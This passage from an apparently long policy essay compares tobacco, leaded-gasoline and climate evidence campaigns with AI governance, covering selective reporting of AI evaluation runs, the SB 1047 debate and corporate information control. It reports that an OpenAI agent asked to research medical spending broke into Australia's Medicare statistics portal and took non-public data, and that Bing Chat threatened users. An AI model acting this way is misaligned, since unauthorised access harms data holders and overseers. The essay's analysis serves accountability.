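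The blog post makes a fair case against calling all these messages misinformation, but a much weaker case that they are harmless, since true statements about other causes can make people less sure about the cause in question. Hueper's work on asbestos was useful to the cigarette companies for the same reason.

A bigger weakness of the design is that Maani and colleagues compared industry messages with independent ones, and had no group that read nothing. Some of the gap may therefore come from independent messages making people more certain, rather than industry messages making them less so. The trials also measured opinions straight after people read a single paragraph, which is very different from a minister deciding how to vote after months of briefings.

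### Winning with other people's results

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test whether tobacco's tactics could work even if every study were honest and every policymaker updated on the evidence by Bayes' rule. In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that the old one works 50% of the time. The new one works 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%.

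In each round, every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on some patients and tells colleagues the results. Scientists who favour the old treatment keep using it, so their own work produces no evidence about the new one. Usually the whole community ends up more than 99% sure of the truth.

Policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical, giving the new treatment a 25% chance on average of being better, and they hear results from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who wants them to believe that the new treatment is worse. The propagandist can use either of two tactics that Weatherall and colleagues take from the tobacco industry:

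- *Selective sharing* means publicising only those genuine results, whoever produced them, that favour one side. The propagandist looks through the scientists' studies and forwards the ones in which the new treatment did badly.
- *Biased production* means running or funding one's own studies and publishing only the favourable ones. The propagandist's experiments are as sound as anyone else's, but the successful ones stay in a drawer.

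Under Bayes' rule each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. After a set of studies, then,

new odds = old odds × 1.22^(successes − failures)

Suppose that 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients. On average, a study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, but by chance about 26% of studies have fewer than five successes. The propagandist then has about five studies to forward, which average three more failures than successes.

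A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists hears ten more successes than failures from them, but about 16 more failures than successes from the propagandist. The net surplus of about six failures cuts the policymaker's odds to less than a third of what they were. A policymaker who started at 25% falls to about 9% after one round and about 1% after three. In the first round, scientists who shared all their results would have seen 20 more successes than failures, enough to take them from even odds to 98% sure. The policymaker and the scientists reach opposite conclusions even though no one has lied.

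In this example, the policymaker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth, partly because some bad results are counted twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If the policymaker recognised the repeats, listening to nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations both ways and found that the propagandist was weaker without double counting, but still effective.

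Adding scientists can make things worse, because a policymaker with time for only ten still hears from only ten, while the propagandist has more misleading chance results to choose from. Longer scientific debates can also hurt. Earlier work with this kind of model found that scientists often do better when they agree slowly, since they are less likely to settle on a mistake. But when a propagandist is winning over the policymakers, each extra round of debate moves the policymakers further from the truth.

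If the scientists influence policymakers more than the propagandist does, the policymakers still reach the truth, but later. Well-meaning people can also cause this delay. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one study from each side in every round, much as the Fairness Doctrine, an American broadcasting rule, encouraged from 1949 to 1987. The policymakers then learned the truth much more slowly than if they had seen every study, and more slowly than if the journalist had picked two at random.

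In Bramoullé and Orset's model, the industry has to pay for every misleading report. Selective sharing costs much less, and it is harder to discredit because the studies are independent of the industry.

### Why small studies help

A propagandist who uses biased production must decide how to divide a research budget. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 patients and the new treatment actually works 55% of the time.

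| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study shows fewer than half successes | Studies worth publishing, on average | Surplus of failures in the published studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | almost none | almost none |

A single study of all 1,000 patients would show a surplus of about 100 successes. That study is close to useless to a propagandist, because chance mostly evens out over 1,000 patients. A propagandist who splits the patients into groups of ten can publish about 26 studies that all suggest the wrong conclusion. No journal would print a study of one patient, so in practice the propagandist picks the smallest size that people will take seriously.

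The same arithmetic applies to selective sharing, except that the scientists themselves split the work into small studies. Universities and journals reward frequent publication, and small studies are quicker and cheaper to run. Weatherall and colleagues suggest giving scientists more credit for large studies, including those that find nothing, and funding a few large projects instead of many small ones.

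A policymaker could also ask how many studies there were. Suppose a policymaker starts with a 25% estimate that the new treatment is better, then sees the five unfavourable ten-patient studies from the earlier example. If the policymaker treats them as all the evidence, the estimate drops below 2%. But suppose 20 studies were done, and only these five showed fewer than half successes. If the new treatment were worse than the old one, about ten of the 20 would be expected to show that result. Five is much closer to the number expected if it were better, and that count alone would raise the estimate from 25% to about 83%.

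The model's policymakers take every result at face value and never ask why the propagandist chose it, which makes them easier to fool than a suspicious minister with good statistical advice. No rival campaigner sends them studies that point the other way. But the model also leaves out lobbying, the corruption of scientists and attacks on reputations, all of which could help a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot establish what happened with tobacco. They argue that it strengthens the historians' case by showing that the propagandist's tactics could have worked without help from culture or campaign money.

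### Many test runs, a few reports

An AI evaluation can be split up in the same way. Suppose the joint laboratory's latest model would complete 55% of month-long research projects in the long run, above the threshold of half. Even an honest test on forty projects has about a one-in-five chance of coming out below half by chance. If the developers split the forty projects into four sets of ten, there is a 70% chance that at least one set will come out below half. They can then send only that set's results to the member states, with a complete and accurate account of how they ran it.

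AI developers can produce small studies far faster than cancer researchers could. They can rerun a model with a different prompt, different tools or a tighter time limit, and often have the result within days. Repeated runs on the same projects are not independent as different patients are, so the figures in the table don't apply exactly. But a developer who chooses the settings may not have to rely on chance to get a low score, because a model with too little time to finish will score badly repeatedly. A developer who reports only those runs is doing something close to what the heart drug companies did when they funded one kind of study and not the other.

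Those who want a halt can use the same method. If the model's true success rate were 45%, which is below the threshold, it would still complete more than half the projects in about 26% of ten-project sets. A rival company or a lagging member state with access to the results could circulate only those sets.

Whichever side chooses the runs to report, the assessor needs to know how many there were, and a register of all test runs is meant to provide that number. Without it, five low scores look like strong evidence that the model is safe. If the assessor knows that they came from 20 comparable runs, the same scores suggest that the model is unsafe.

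## Leaded gasoline and the demand for proof of harm

For about forty years, the makers of leaded gasoline paid for nearly all the American research on how lead affects health. This made their task easier than that of the cigarette companies, which had to argue against research by others. Over the same period, the makers of leaded gasoline insisted that anyone who wanted to restrict their product must first prove that it was doing harm.

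General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. The fuel went on sale in 1923 as "Ethyl Gasoline", with no mention of lead on the label. Workers making the additive at three plants in New Jersey and Ohio soon began to hallucinate. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports 13 to 15 known deaths across the three plants and more than 300 men who became psychotic. The 1924 deaths at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, brought the danger to public attention.

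The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference of industrialists, trade unionists and public health experts. According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Cumming told them that no federal law would let his service control the additive, even if they found it harmful. Everyone agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop, and Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, promised to end them.

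Participants at the conference disagreed about exhaust fumes. Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that leaded gasoline would spread lead through the whole population. But the fuel was only two years old, and they had little evidence. Most of the data presented came from the companies or from government studies that the companies had sponsored.

### Kehoe's offer

Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old physician whom General Motors had hired a year earlier to investigate the plants, then said that if anyone could show that leaded gasoline was an actual hazard, its distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". But he said nobody should throw away a material so useful for saving fuel "on the basis of opinion". Alan Loeb, whose research Nriagu draws on, calls this position the Kehoe Rule.

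Kehoe did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and nobody could have forced Ethyl to keep the promise. Loeb points out that the arrangement suited Ethyl whether or not leaded exhaust was harmful. If it proved harmless, selling the fuel would have been the right decision. If it proved harmful, the proof would take many years, and Ethyl would profit in the meantime while the public breathed the lead. Ethyl's penalty for being wrong (F, as defined earlier) was close to zero.

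The medical director of a New York hospital suggested the opposite rule. Because the fuel was under suspicion, he said, the companies should withhold it until somebody conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. Taken literally, that rule would ban almost everything, because no study can rule out every possible harm. J. F. Cole, who defended leaded gasoline in the 1970s, correctly complained that people who demanded proof of safety never defined "proof". Kehoe had never defined proof of harm either. Modern rules that require makers to show safety can avoid this problem by specifying the tests in advance.

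### How the study passed to the industry

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid only with public money, to report by January 1926 if possible. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided its distribution and use were properly regulated. It also warned that conditions might become very different if the fuel became widely used. The committee said the small amounts of lead it had found stored in people's bodies might eventually cause poisoning or chronic disease, so the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

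In 1926, the committee found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. But the Public Health Service refused to pay for further study. It took Kehoe's advice that, since there was no sign of immediate danger to the public, the industry most concerned should bear the cost. The committee's finding was also widely misreported as having cleared leaded gasoline.

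Sales did not resume until June 1926, thirteen months after they stopped. While sales were stopped, each month of study cost the makers money, so they had every reason to want a quick answer. Suspending training at the joint laboratory would likewise remove the incentive for delay. But the committee had less than eight months, far too little time to detect a slow poison. Once the fuel was back on sale, the makers had no reason to hurry the longer study, which they were now paying for.

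### One laboratory's data

The lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. In a letter to the university's president, he described the laboratory as the only source of new information on health standards for lead.

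Other scientists could do little to correct him. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) say in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the industry restricted the publication of research on the hazards that it had not approved. The vast majority of relevant studies published before the early 1970s were favourable to the industry.

Kehoe's main claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body, harmless below a certain level. He had found it in the blood of workers at the Dayton plant who never handled the additive. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated these men too, he went to a village outside Mexico City, found lead in the villagers and took this as confirmation. The villagers were eating from dishes that contained lead, which Kehoe had measured himself but dismissed as a cause.

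If everyone naturally carried lead, finding it in city dwellers would not show that it came from exhaust. To test whether people naturally carried lead, someone had to find people, or human remains, never exposed to industrial lead.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth and kept finding far more lead in his samples than theory predicted. He built an ultra-clean laboratory with filtered air and purified water, then measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age, deep-sea tuna and layers of Greenland ice. In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead, and he argued that the level Kehoe called "normal" was typical but not natural.

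The two men's figures for lead in the air differed even more. The table compares them with levels the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later used.

| Level | Micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air |
|---|---|
| Patterson's estimate for air before industry | 0.0005 |
| US limit set in 2008 | 0.15 |
| City air in the 1960s | about 1 |
| US limit set in 1978 | 1.5 |
| Level behind the EPA's 1972 proposal | 2 |
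| Level that Kehoe estimated to be safe | about 100 |

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper. He wrote to the editor that Patterson was woefully ignorant of the subject but that the paper should be printed so that Patterson could "display these faults". The letter suggests that Kehoe believed what he said in public. Nothing in these accounts resembles Fred Panzer's memo about the tobacco industry's "holding strategy". An expert who is sincerely wrong can delay a decision as effectively as a cynical one if nobody else has the data to correct him.

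In June 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since 1937, despite a huge growth in traffic. Needleman points out that the early measurements included more industrial sites than the later ones, which alone may have produced the downward trend. When Muskie asked whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning, Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

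Patterson testified a week later. When Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural lead levels from typical ones, he replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He also said that public health agencies had failed in their duty by working with the lead industry to decide whether lead was dangerous.

Patterson also said that he was punished for his views. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he wrote that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favourable results. Afterwards, by his account, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him, and some trustees of his university tried to have him fired. He wrote this decades later, and the order of events does not prove that Ethyl caused him to lose the contracts.

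Most of this history comes from people on Patterson's side. Needleman's research linked low levels of lead to lower intelligence in children, and the lead industry tried to discredit him for it. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the rule that eventually restricted leaded gasoline. But Kehoe's offer and testimony are in public transcripts, and later research supported Patterson.

### What ended the delay

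By the early 1970s American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had given the EPA the power to regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency gave the job to Kenneth Bridbord, who had just finished his medical training, and David Hanson, who had just left graduate school, mainly because nobody else was available.

The EPA made its first proposal on 23 February 1972, arguing that air containing more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre helped push people's blood lead above 40 micrograms per decilitre, where early signs of damage appeared. The argument relied on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. The industry attacked the equation, and when the agency published seven scientific questions and invited answers, independent scientists also pointed out weaknesses in the data behind it.

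These objections were right, and the EPA stopped relying on the equation. Bridbord's team turned to evidence that children were absorbing lead from dirt and dust near busy roads. On 10 January 1973 the agency proposed a new rule to cut the total amount of lead from vehicles, without setting a target for lead in the air. Dealing with the objections took ten and a half months and left the rule better supported. The case for reducing lead did not depend on the weak argument that the objections had exposed.

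The agency also chose not to rely on Patterson's findings, although it thought he was probably right. The findings were hard to translate into a limit on lead in gasoline, and the industry had spent years attacking them. If a court had rejected his studies, it might have struck down the rule too.

Some of the strongest opposition came from other public health officials. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Many specialists thought old lead paint was the real danger to children and feared that a campaign against gasoline would take money away from efforts to address it. Bridbord and Hanson attribute some of the department's hostility to resentment of the new agency but accept that the concern about paint was genuine. The industry cultivated these scientists,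 much as the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model forwards other people's honest results.

An expert panel from the National Research Council did not settle the question either. The EPA had commissioned the panel's assessment expecting it to be independent, but several members and advisers had ties to the oil and lead additive industries. Kehoe was a consultant to the panel. Needleman names four scientists with long experience of lead whom the organisers passed over, including Patterson. The EPA did not base its rule on the panel's 1972 report, but the lead industry cited the report as evidence that there was nothing to worry about.

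In October 1973 an Arab oil embargo left drivers queuing for gasoline, and senior officials told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was politically impossible. But the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked a federal appeals court to make the EPA decide whether to regulate lead on health grounds. On 28 October the court gave the agency 30 days to do so. The order left the conclusion to the EPA, but the agency could no longer put off the decision by gathering more evidence.

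The final rule followed on 6 December. It was meant to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% from their 1971 level by 1980. The industry had predicted that removing lead would endanger as many as 50 refineries. Only one closed. It was small and old, and its owners blamed the rule.

Ethyl went to court, and a three-judge panel set the rule aside on 28 January 1975. The full appeals court reheard the case, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, and upheld the rule on 19 March 1976. It held that "will endanger" did not require proof of actual harm. The court reasoned that danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a small chance of a grave harm can be enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. Fifty-one years after Kehoe's offer, and more than four years after the EPA's first proposal, the government could act without first proving that leaded gasoline was injuring people.

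Between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%. Reductions in lead from food and paint contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson report that removing lead from gasoline was probably the main cause. The health rule was only partly responsible for that removal. Most new cars needed catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits, and because lead ruins converters, a separate EPA rule required nearly lead-free gasoline for those cars. Leaded gasoline would have declined even if the health argument had failed, though more slowly.

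Researchers could also gather better evidence once children had less lead in their blood. Before the phase-out began, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms per decilitre, so there were almost no children with lower levels to compare them with. The level that worried doctors fell from 40 in the early 1970s to 10 by 2009 as studies found harm at lower and lower doses. Some of the proof that Kehoe's rule required before sales stopped could be gathered only after they stopped.

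### The call for evidence-based AI policy

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a similar demand for proof in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Members of Congress said there was little evidence for such harm and worried about unintended effects on American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

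People who demanded proof of harm from AI had a stronger case than Kehoe in one respect, because tetraethyl lead had already killed people by the time he spoke, while no AI model had caused mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish the *marginal risk*, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems. Without some such test, regulators could use almost any frightening forecast to justify almost any rule.

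*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, makes a more limited demand for a high standard of evidence when governments pursue "highly committal policy". This is reasonable, because a rule that shuts down a line of research does considerable harm if the fear behind it is mistaken. The article also proposes four milestones, including a list of the ways AI could cause harm and research on the marginal risk of each.

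Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. For example, other researchers had already published a large catalogue of AI risks, and it is unclear what more the first milestone requires. A government could therefore wait indefinitely, just as Ethyl could wait for a "hazard" that Kehoe had never defined.

Casper and colleagues mainly reply by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, as ingredient bans do for food. *Process* rules govern how developers do it, and often require them to record or disclose something, as nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost.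 They list 15 process rules, including registering models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

On this view, SB 1047's audits did not need strong evidence of danger, but its ban on releasing certain models may have. Opponents can answer that process rules such as audits lead to tougher rules, because the information collected may later be used to support them. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy want.

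Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or software companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded companies including Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the companies. Readers should have had that information, particularly in an article about how much evidence governments need before regulating such companies. But the ties do not show that the argument is wrong, or that the five authors did not believe it.

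In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller version of their case in a scientific journal, this time naming authors' links to companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Databricks. They acknowledge that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to play up uncertainty, and that calls for evidence have been used to excuse inaction. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, protect independent researchers from legal threats and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Most of these are process rules, so the two groups now agree on much of what governments should do first.

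The disagreement remains over a halt, which is about as strong a commitment as a policy can make. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe from further training at 5%. Under Kehoe's rule, training would continue, because 5% is nowhere near proof of an actual hazard. The same 5% might justify a halt under the reasoning in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* if the catastrophe were grave. But the EPA had measurements of lead in children, whereas critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would call the panel's 5% meaningless. Lead is also a one-sided precedent, because it became famous after the people who raised the alarm turned out to be right.

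Bommasani's group suggests narrowing the dispute by agreeing in advance on what evidence will lead to what response. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The joint laboratory's charter does this with its threshold of half the projects. Kehoe also promised a response, but he never said what evidence would prompt it.

### Who holds the information about AI risks

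Agreeing on the evidence in advance is not enough if one party controls who collects and sees it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe four ways AI companies could keep outsiders from understanding a risk. The history of leaded gasoline has an example of each.

| Practice | What a company does | Example from leaded gasoline |
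|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influences what researchers study and how | The industry paid for Kehoe's studies, whose comparison groups had also absorbed lead |
| Information visibility | Controls what people inside and outside the company can see | The industry restricted publication without its prior approval |
| Perceived credibility | Influences how far people trust the evidence | Industry representatives met the head of the EPA to discredit Bridbord |
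| Information acknowledgment | Avoids or limits recognition of the risk | The makers left the word "lead" off the label |

The first practice can occur without a biased study. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns employees not to describe a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer might later use the emails in court. A company that follows this advice may have few records of risks that its own engineers noticed.

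Microsoft's Bing Chat is an example of the second. The chatbot began threatening some users soon after Microsoft announced it in February 2023. Microsoft worked to fix the problem but never published a report on the cause. No law required a report, and the harm was slight, but other developers might still have learned something from one.

On the fourth, *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Many of these companies use AI rather than develop it. Their silence doesn't show that they manage the risks badly, but outsiders can't tell a careful company that says nothing from a careless one. Disclosing risks earns a company little credit and may invite criticism, so keeping quiet can be sensible even for a company with nothing to hide.

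After an incident in 2026, OpenAI controlled nearly all the evidence about what its agent had done to a government's computers. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

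OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The government received its first notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it.

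OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review, so it may not have known about it for most of the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to explain. The timeline doesn't show whether OpenAI was checking the facts, working through other incidents from the same review, taking legal advice or reluctant to report the breach. The email described the vulnerability, said that OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

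Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" but said the agent's behaviour was a warning. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote, "We also should have handled our response better." Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

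Australia could not have started an investigation during the gap, because its security agencies had not detected the breach. Even after the email arrived, ABC News reported, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

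## Climate change and attacks on the people who assess the evidence

Kehoe could resist his critics for decades because almost nobody else had data on lead in the body. Fossil fuel companies never had that advantage, because governments and universities ran their own climate research. In 1988 two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the whole literature every few years and report to governments. Finding flaws in one study achieves little when dozens of others agree with it, but attacking the reviewers can achieve more because a minister who stops trusting them may never look at the evidence.

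### What Exxon's scientists forecast

The oil companies also employed their own climate scientists. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the forecasts of Exxon's scientists with the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 usable forecasts in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Twelve of the forecasts came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from outside research.

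A forecast of warming can fail because it gets the climate wrong or because it guesses wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Supran and colleagues therefore used two tests. One compared the forecast warming per decade with the real figure. The other allowed for emissions by using *radiative forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases, and asked how much warming each forecast implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

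implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. A forecast passed if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between forecast and observation included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it shows, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 passed the second. The paper's headline figure, that 63 to 83% of the forecasts were accurate, is the range across both tests and both ways of counting.

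A vague forecast passes such a test more easily than a precise one, so they also gave each forecast a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no warming)

The average score was 67%, so the typical error was about a third of what a forecast of no warming would have given. The earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted too much warming and was less accurate than a forecast of none. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first test.

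In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet understood the climate well enough to "make reasonable predictions". The next year the company complained in a press release that the error bars on a well-known temperature graph were "huge". The average uncertainty in the company's own models was about 21%, about the same as in independent models.

Nobody in 1982 could have known how accurate these forecasts would prove, but executives could have known that their own scientists broadly agreed with scientists outside the company, which is enough to make Raymond's statement misleading. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so the company did not hide all of this research. ExxonMobil has replied that people who say "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions. Supran and Oreskes also have a stake, which they disclose. Both have given expert input to lawsuits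 against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns to sell those companies' shares. That is a good reason to check their arithmetic, which anyone can do because the documents and the temperature records are public.

### The industry's review of its own arguments

In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. The coalition told politicians and journalists in leaflets that the role of greenhouse gases was poorly understood. In 1995 its technical committee drafted a primer on the science, written mainly by Leonard Bernstein, a chemical engineer at Mobil. The draft called the basic science of the greenhouse effect "well established" and said it "cannot be denied", but also stressed that the size and timing of the warming were hard to predict.

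The draft then reviewed the arguments of scientists who rejected the mainstream view, including the idea that changes in the sun explained recent warming. It found that these theories raised interesting questions but "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model". The coalition cut that section before it circulated the primer. The cut became public in 2009, when Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times* reported on papers from a lawsuit. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told Revkin that its leaders had not known of a gap between the campaign and the advisers' views.

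The cut is stronger evidence of bad faith than the draft. The draft accepted the basic science, but a coalition member could do that and still sincerely doubt the forecasts. It is harder to find an honest reason for removing the pages that showed why the weakest objections failed.

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, representatives of Exxon, Chevron and several conservative policy groups drafted a communications plan at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. They wrote that they would achieve victory when, among other things, "recognition of uncertainties becomes part of the 'conventional wisdom'". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists with no long history in the debate, and to spend about $5 million on a centre to supply politicians and journalists with material on climate science.

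Somebody leaked the plan to the *New York Times* within weeks. Because it was a draft, it is better evidence of what the people who wrote it wanted than of what they did. But Republican politicians later received similar advice. *Law and Climate Disinformation* (Kuh, 2026) quotes a 2002 memo in which the strategist Frank Luntz told them to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" and to defer to scientists. A politician who follows that advice needs some scientists to defer to and needs the public to distrust the rest.

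### The campaign against Benjamin Santer

Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the lead author of Chapter 8 of the IPCC's 1995 report, which assessed whether scientists could yet detect a human influence on the climate. In November 1995 delegates from nearly a hundred governments met in Madrid and, over the objections of some oil exporters, approved a summary saying that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Exxon's own scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, so the finding came at the early end of their range.

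After Madrid, Santer revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and other scientists, including a US request that authors finish their chapters only after the Madrid discussions. He also removed a closing summary because no other chapter had one.

In the spring of 1996 the Global Climate Coalition circulated a report accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", a phrase that echoed the ethnic cleansing of the recent war in Bosnia. On 12 June the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that somebody had changed or deleted more than 15 sections of chapter 8 after the scientists had accepted what they thought was the final text, and that this hid their doubts from policymakers. Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had run a medical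 research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and had no part in writing the IPCC report.

The edits did delete sentences, including one that said none of the cited studies had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases caused the observed changes. A reader who knew only about that deletion could reasonably suspect a cover-up.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors had to take account of review comments. Governments approved the short summary line by line but accepted the chapters only as a whole, and the authors remained responsible for the text. No rule barred changes after Madrid. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, himself an IPCC author, later studied the affair. They rejected the charge against Santer but found that the rules set no clear point at which a chapter became final. This gap gave Seitz's complaint some force, but it did not make the edits improper.

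Santer and about 40 other scientists replied in the *Journal* on 25 June that he had followed the procedure and that the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders backed him, and the American Meteorological Society joined other scientists in an open letter of support. In 1999 the IPCC changed its procedures and appointed review editors to check that authors dealt properly with comments. The finding stood, and by 2021, as Kuh notes, the IPCC's wording had changed from "discernible" to "unequivocal".

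Seitz's article did not try to show that the climate was not changing, or that people were not changing it. To settle the question he raised, a reader would have to compare two drafts of a technical chapter, find the review comments and know the rules. Few would do that, and Santer needed far more time to answer the charge than Seitz had needed to make it.

The joint laboratory's panel could face the same attack. Suppose it replaces the eight leaked projects after the member states have seen its first report, and the model crosses the threshold again. An honest assessor should make this correction, but an opponent could say that the panel changed the test until it got the answer it wanted. The panel could defend itself much better if it had published both versions, the reason for each change and the name of the person who asked for it.

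So many other climate scientists have been sued that a nonprofit, the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, now gives them free legal help, according to Kuh, who sits on its board. Michael Mann, whose temperature graph ExxonMobil had criticized, sued two writers for defamation in 2012. A jury awarded him more than $1 million in 2024, but a judge cut that to a few thousand dollars the next year. Suing is a slow remedy for an assessor whose finding needs a decision within weeks.

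Kuh points out that the share of Americans who said they believed in climate change fell after attacks on climate scientists. That sequence is weak evidence that the attacks caused the fall, and Kuh accepts that nobody can know what American policy would have been without the industry's campaign.

### From denying the science to arguing for delay

As the evidence grew, outright denial became harder to sustain. *Discourses of Climate Delay* (Lamb et al., 2020) collected arguments that accept human-caused warming but justify doing little about it for now, and sorted 12 of them into four groups. The table gives an example from each group, with an invented counterpart for a crossing finding.

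| Argument | In climate policy | After a crossing finding |
|---|---|---|
| Others should act first | Our country produces a tiny share of emissions | Laboratories outside the agreement are still training |
| Drastic change is unnecessary | New technology will solve the problem | Better monitoring will be ready in time |
| Action would do too much harm | Higher fuel prices will hurt the poor | A halt will hold up new medicines |
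| Action is hopeless | Society cannot change fast enough | Somebody will build it anyway |

Lamb and colleagues accept that many of these arguments contain some truth and that people often make them in good faith. The first argument is a serious one about AI, since a country that halts development alone does lose ground to its rivals. They compiled the list largely from their own judgement as social scientists. It helps readers recognize such arguments but does not measure how common or effective they are.

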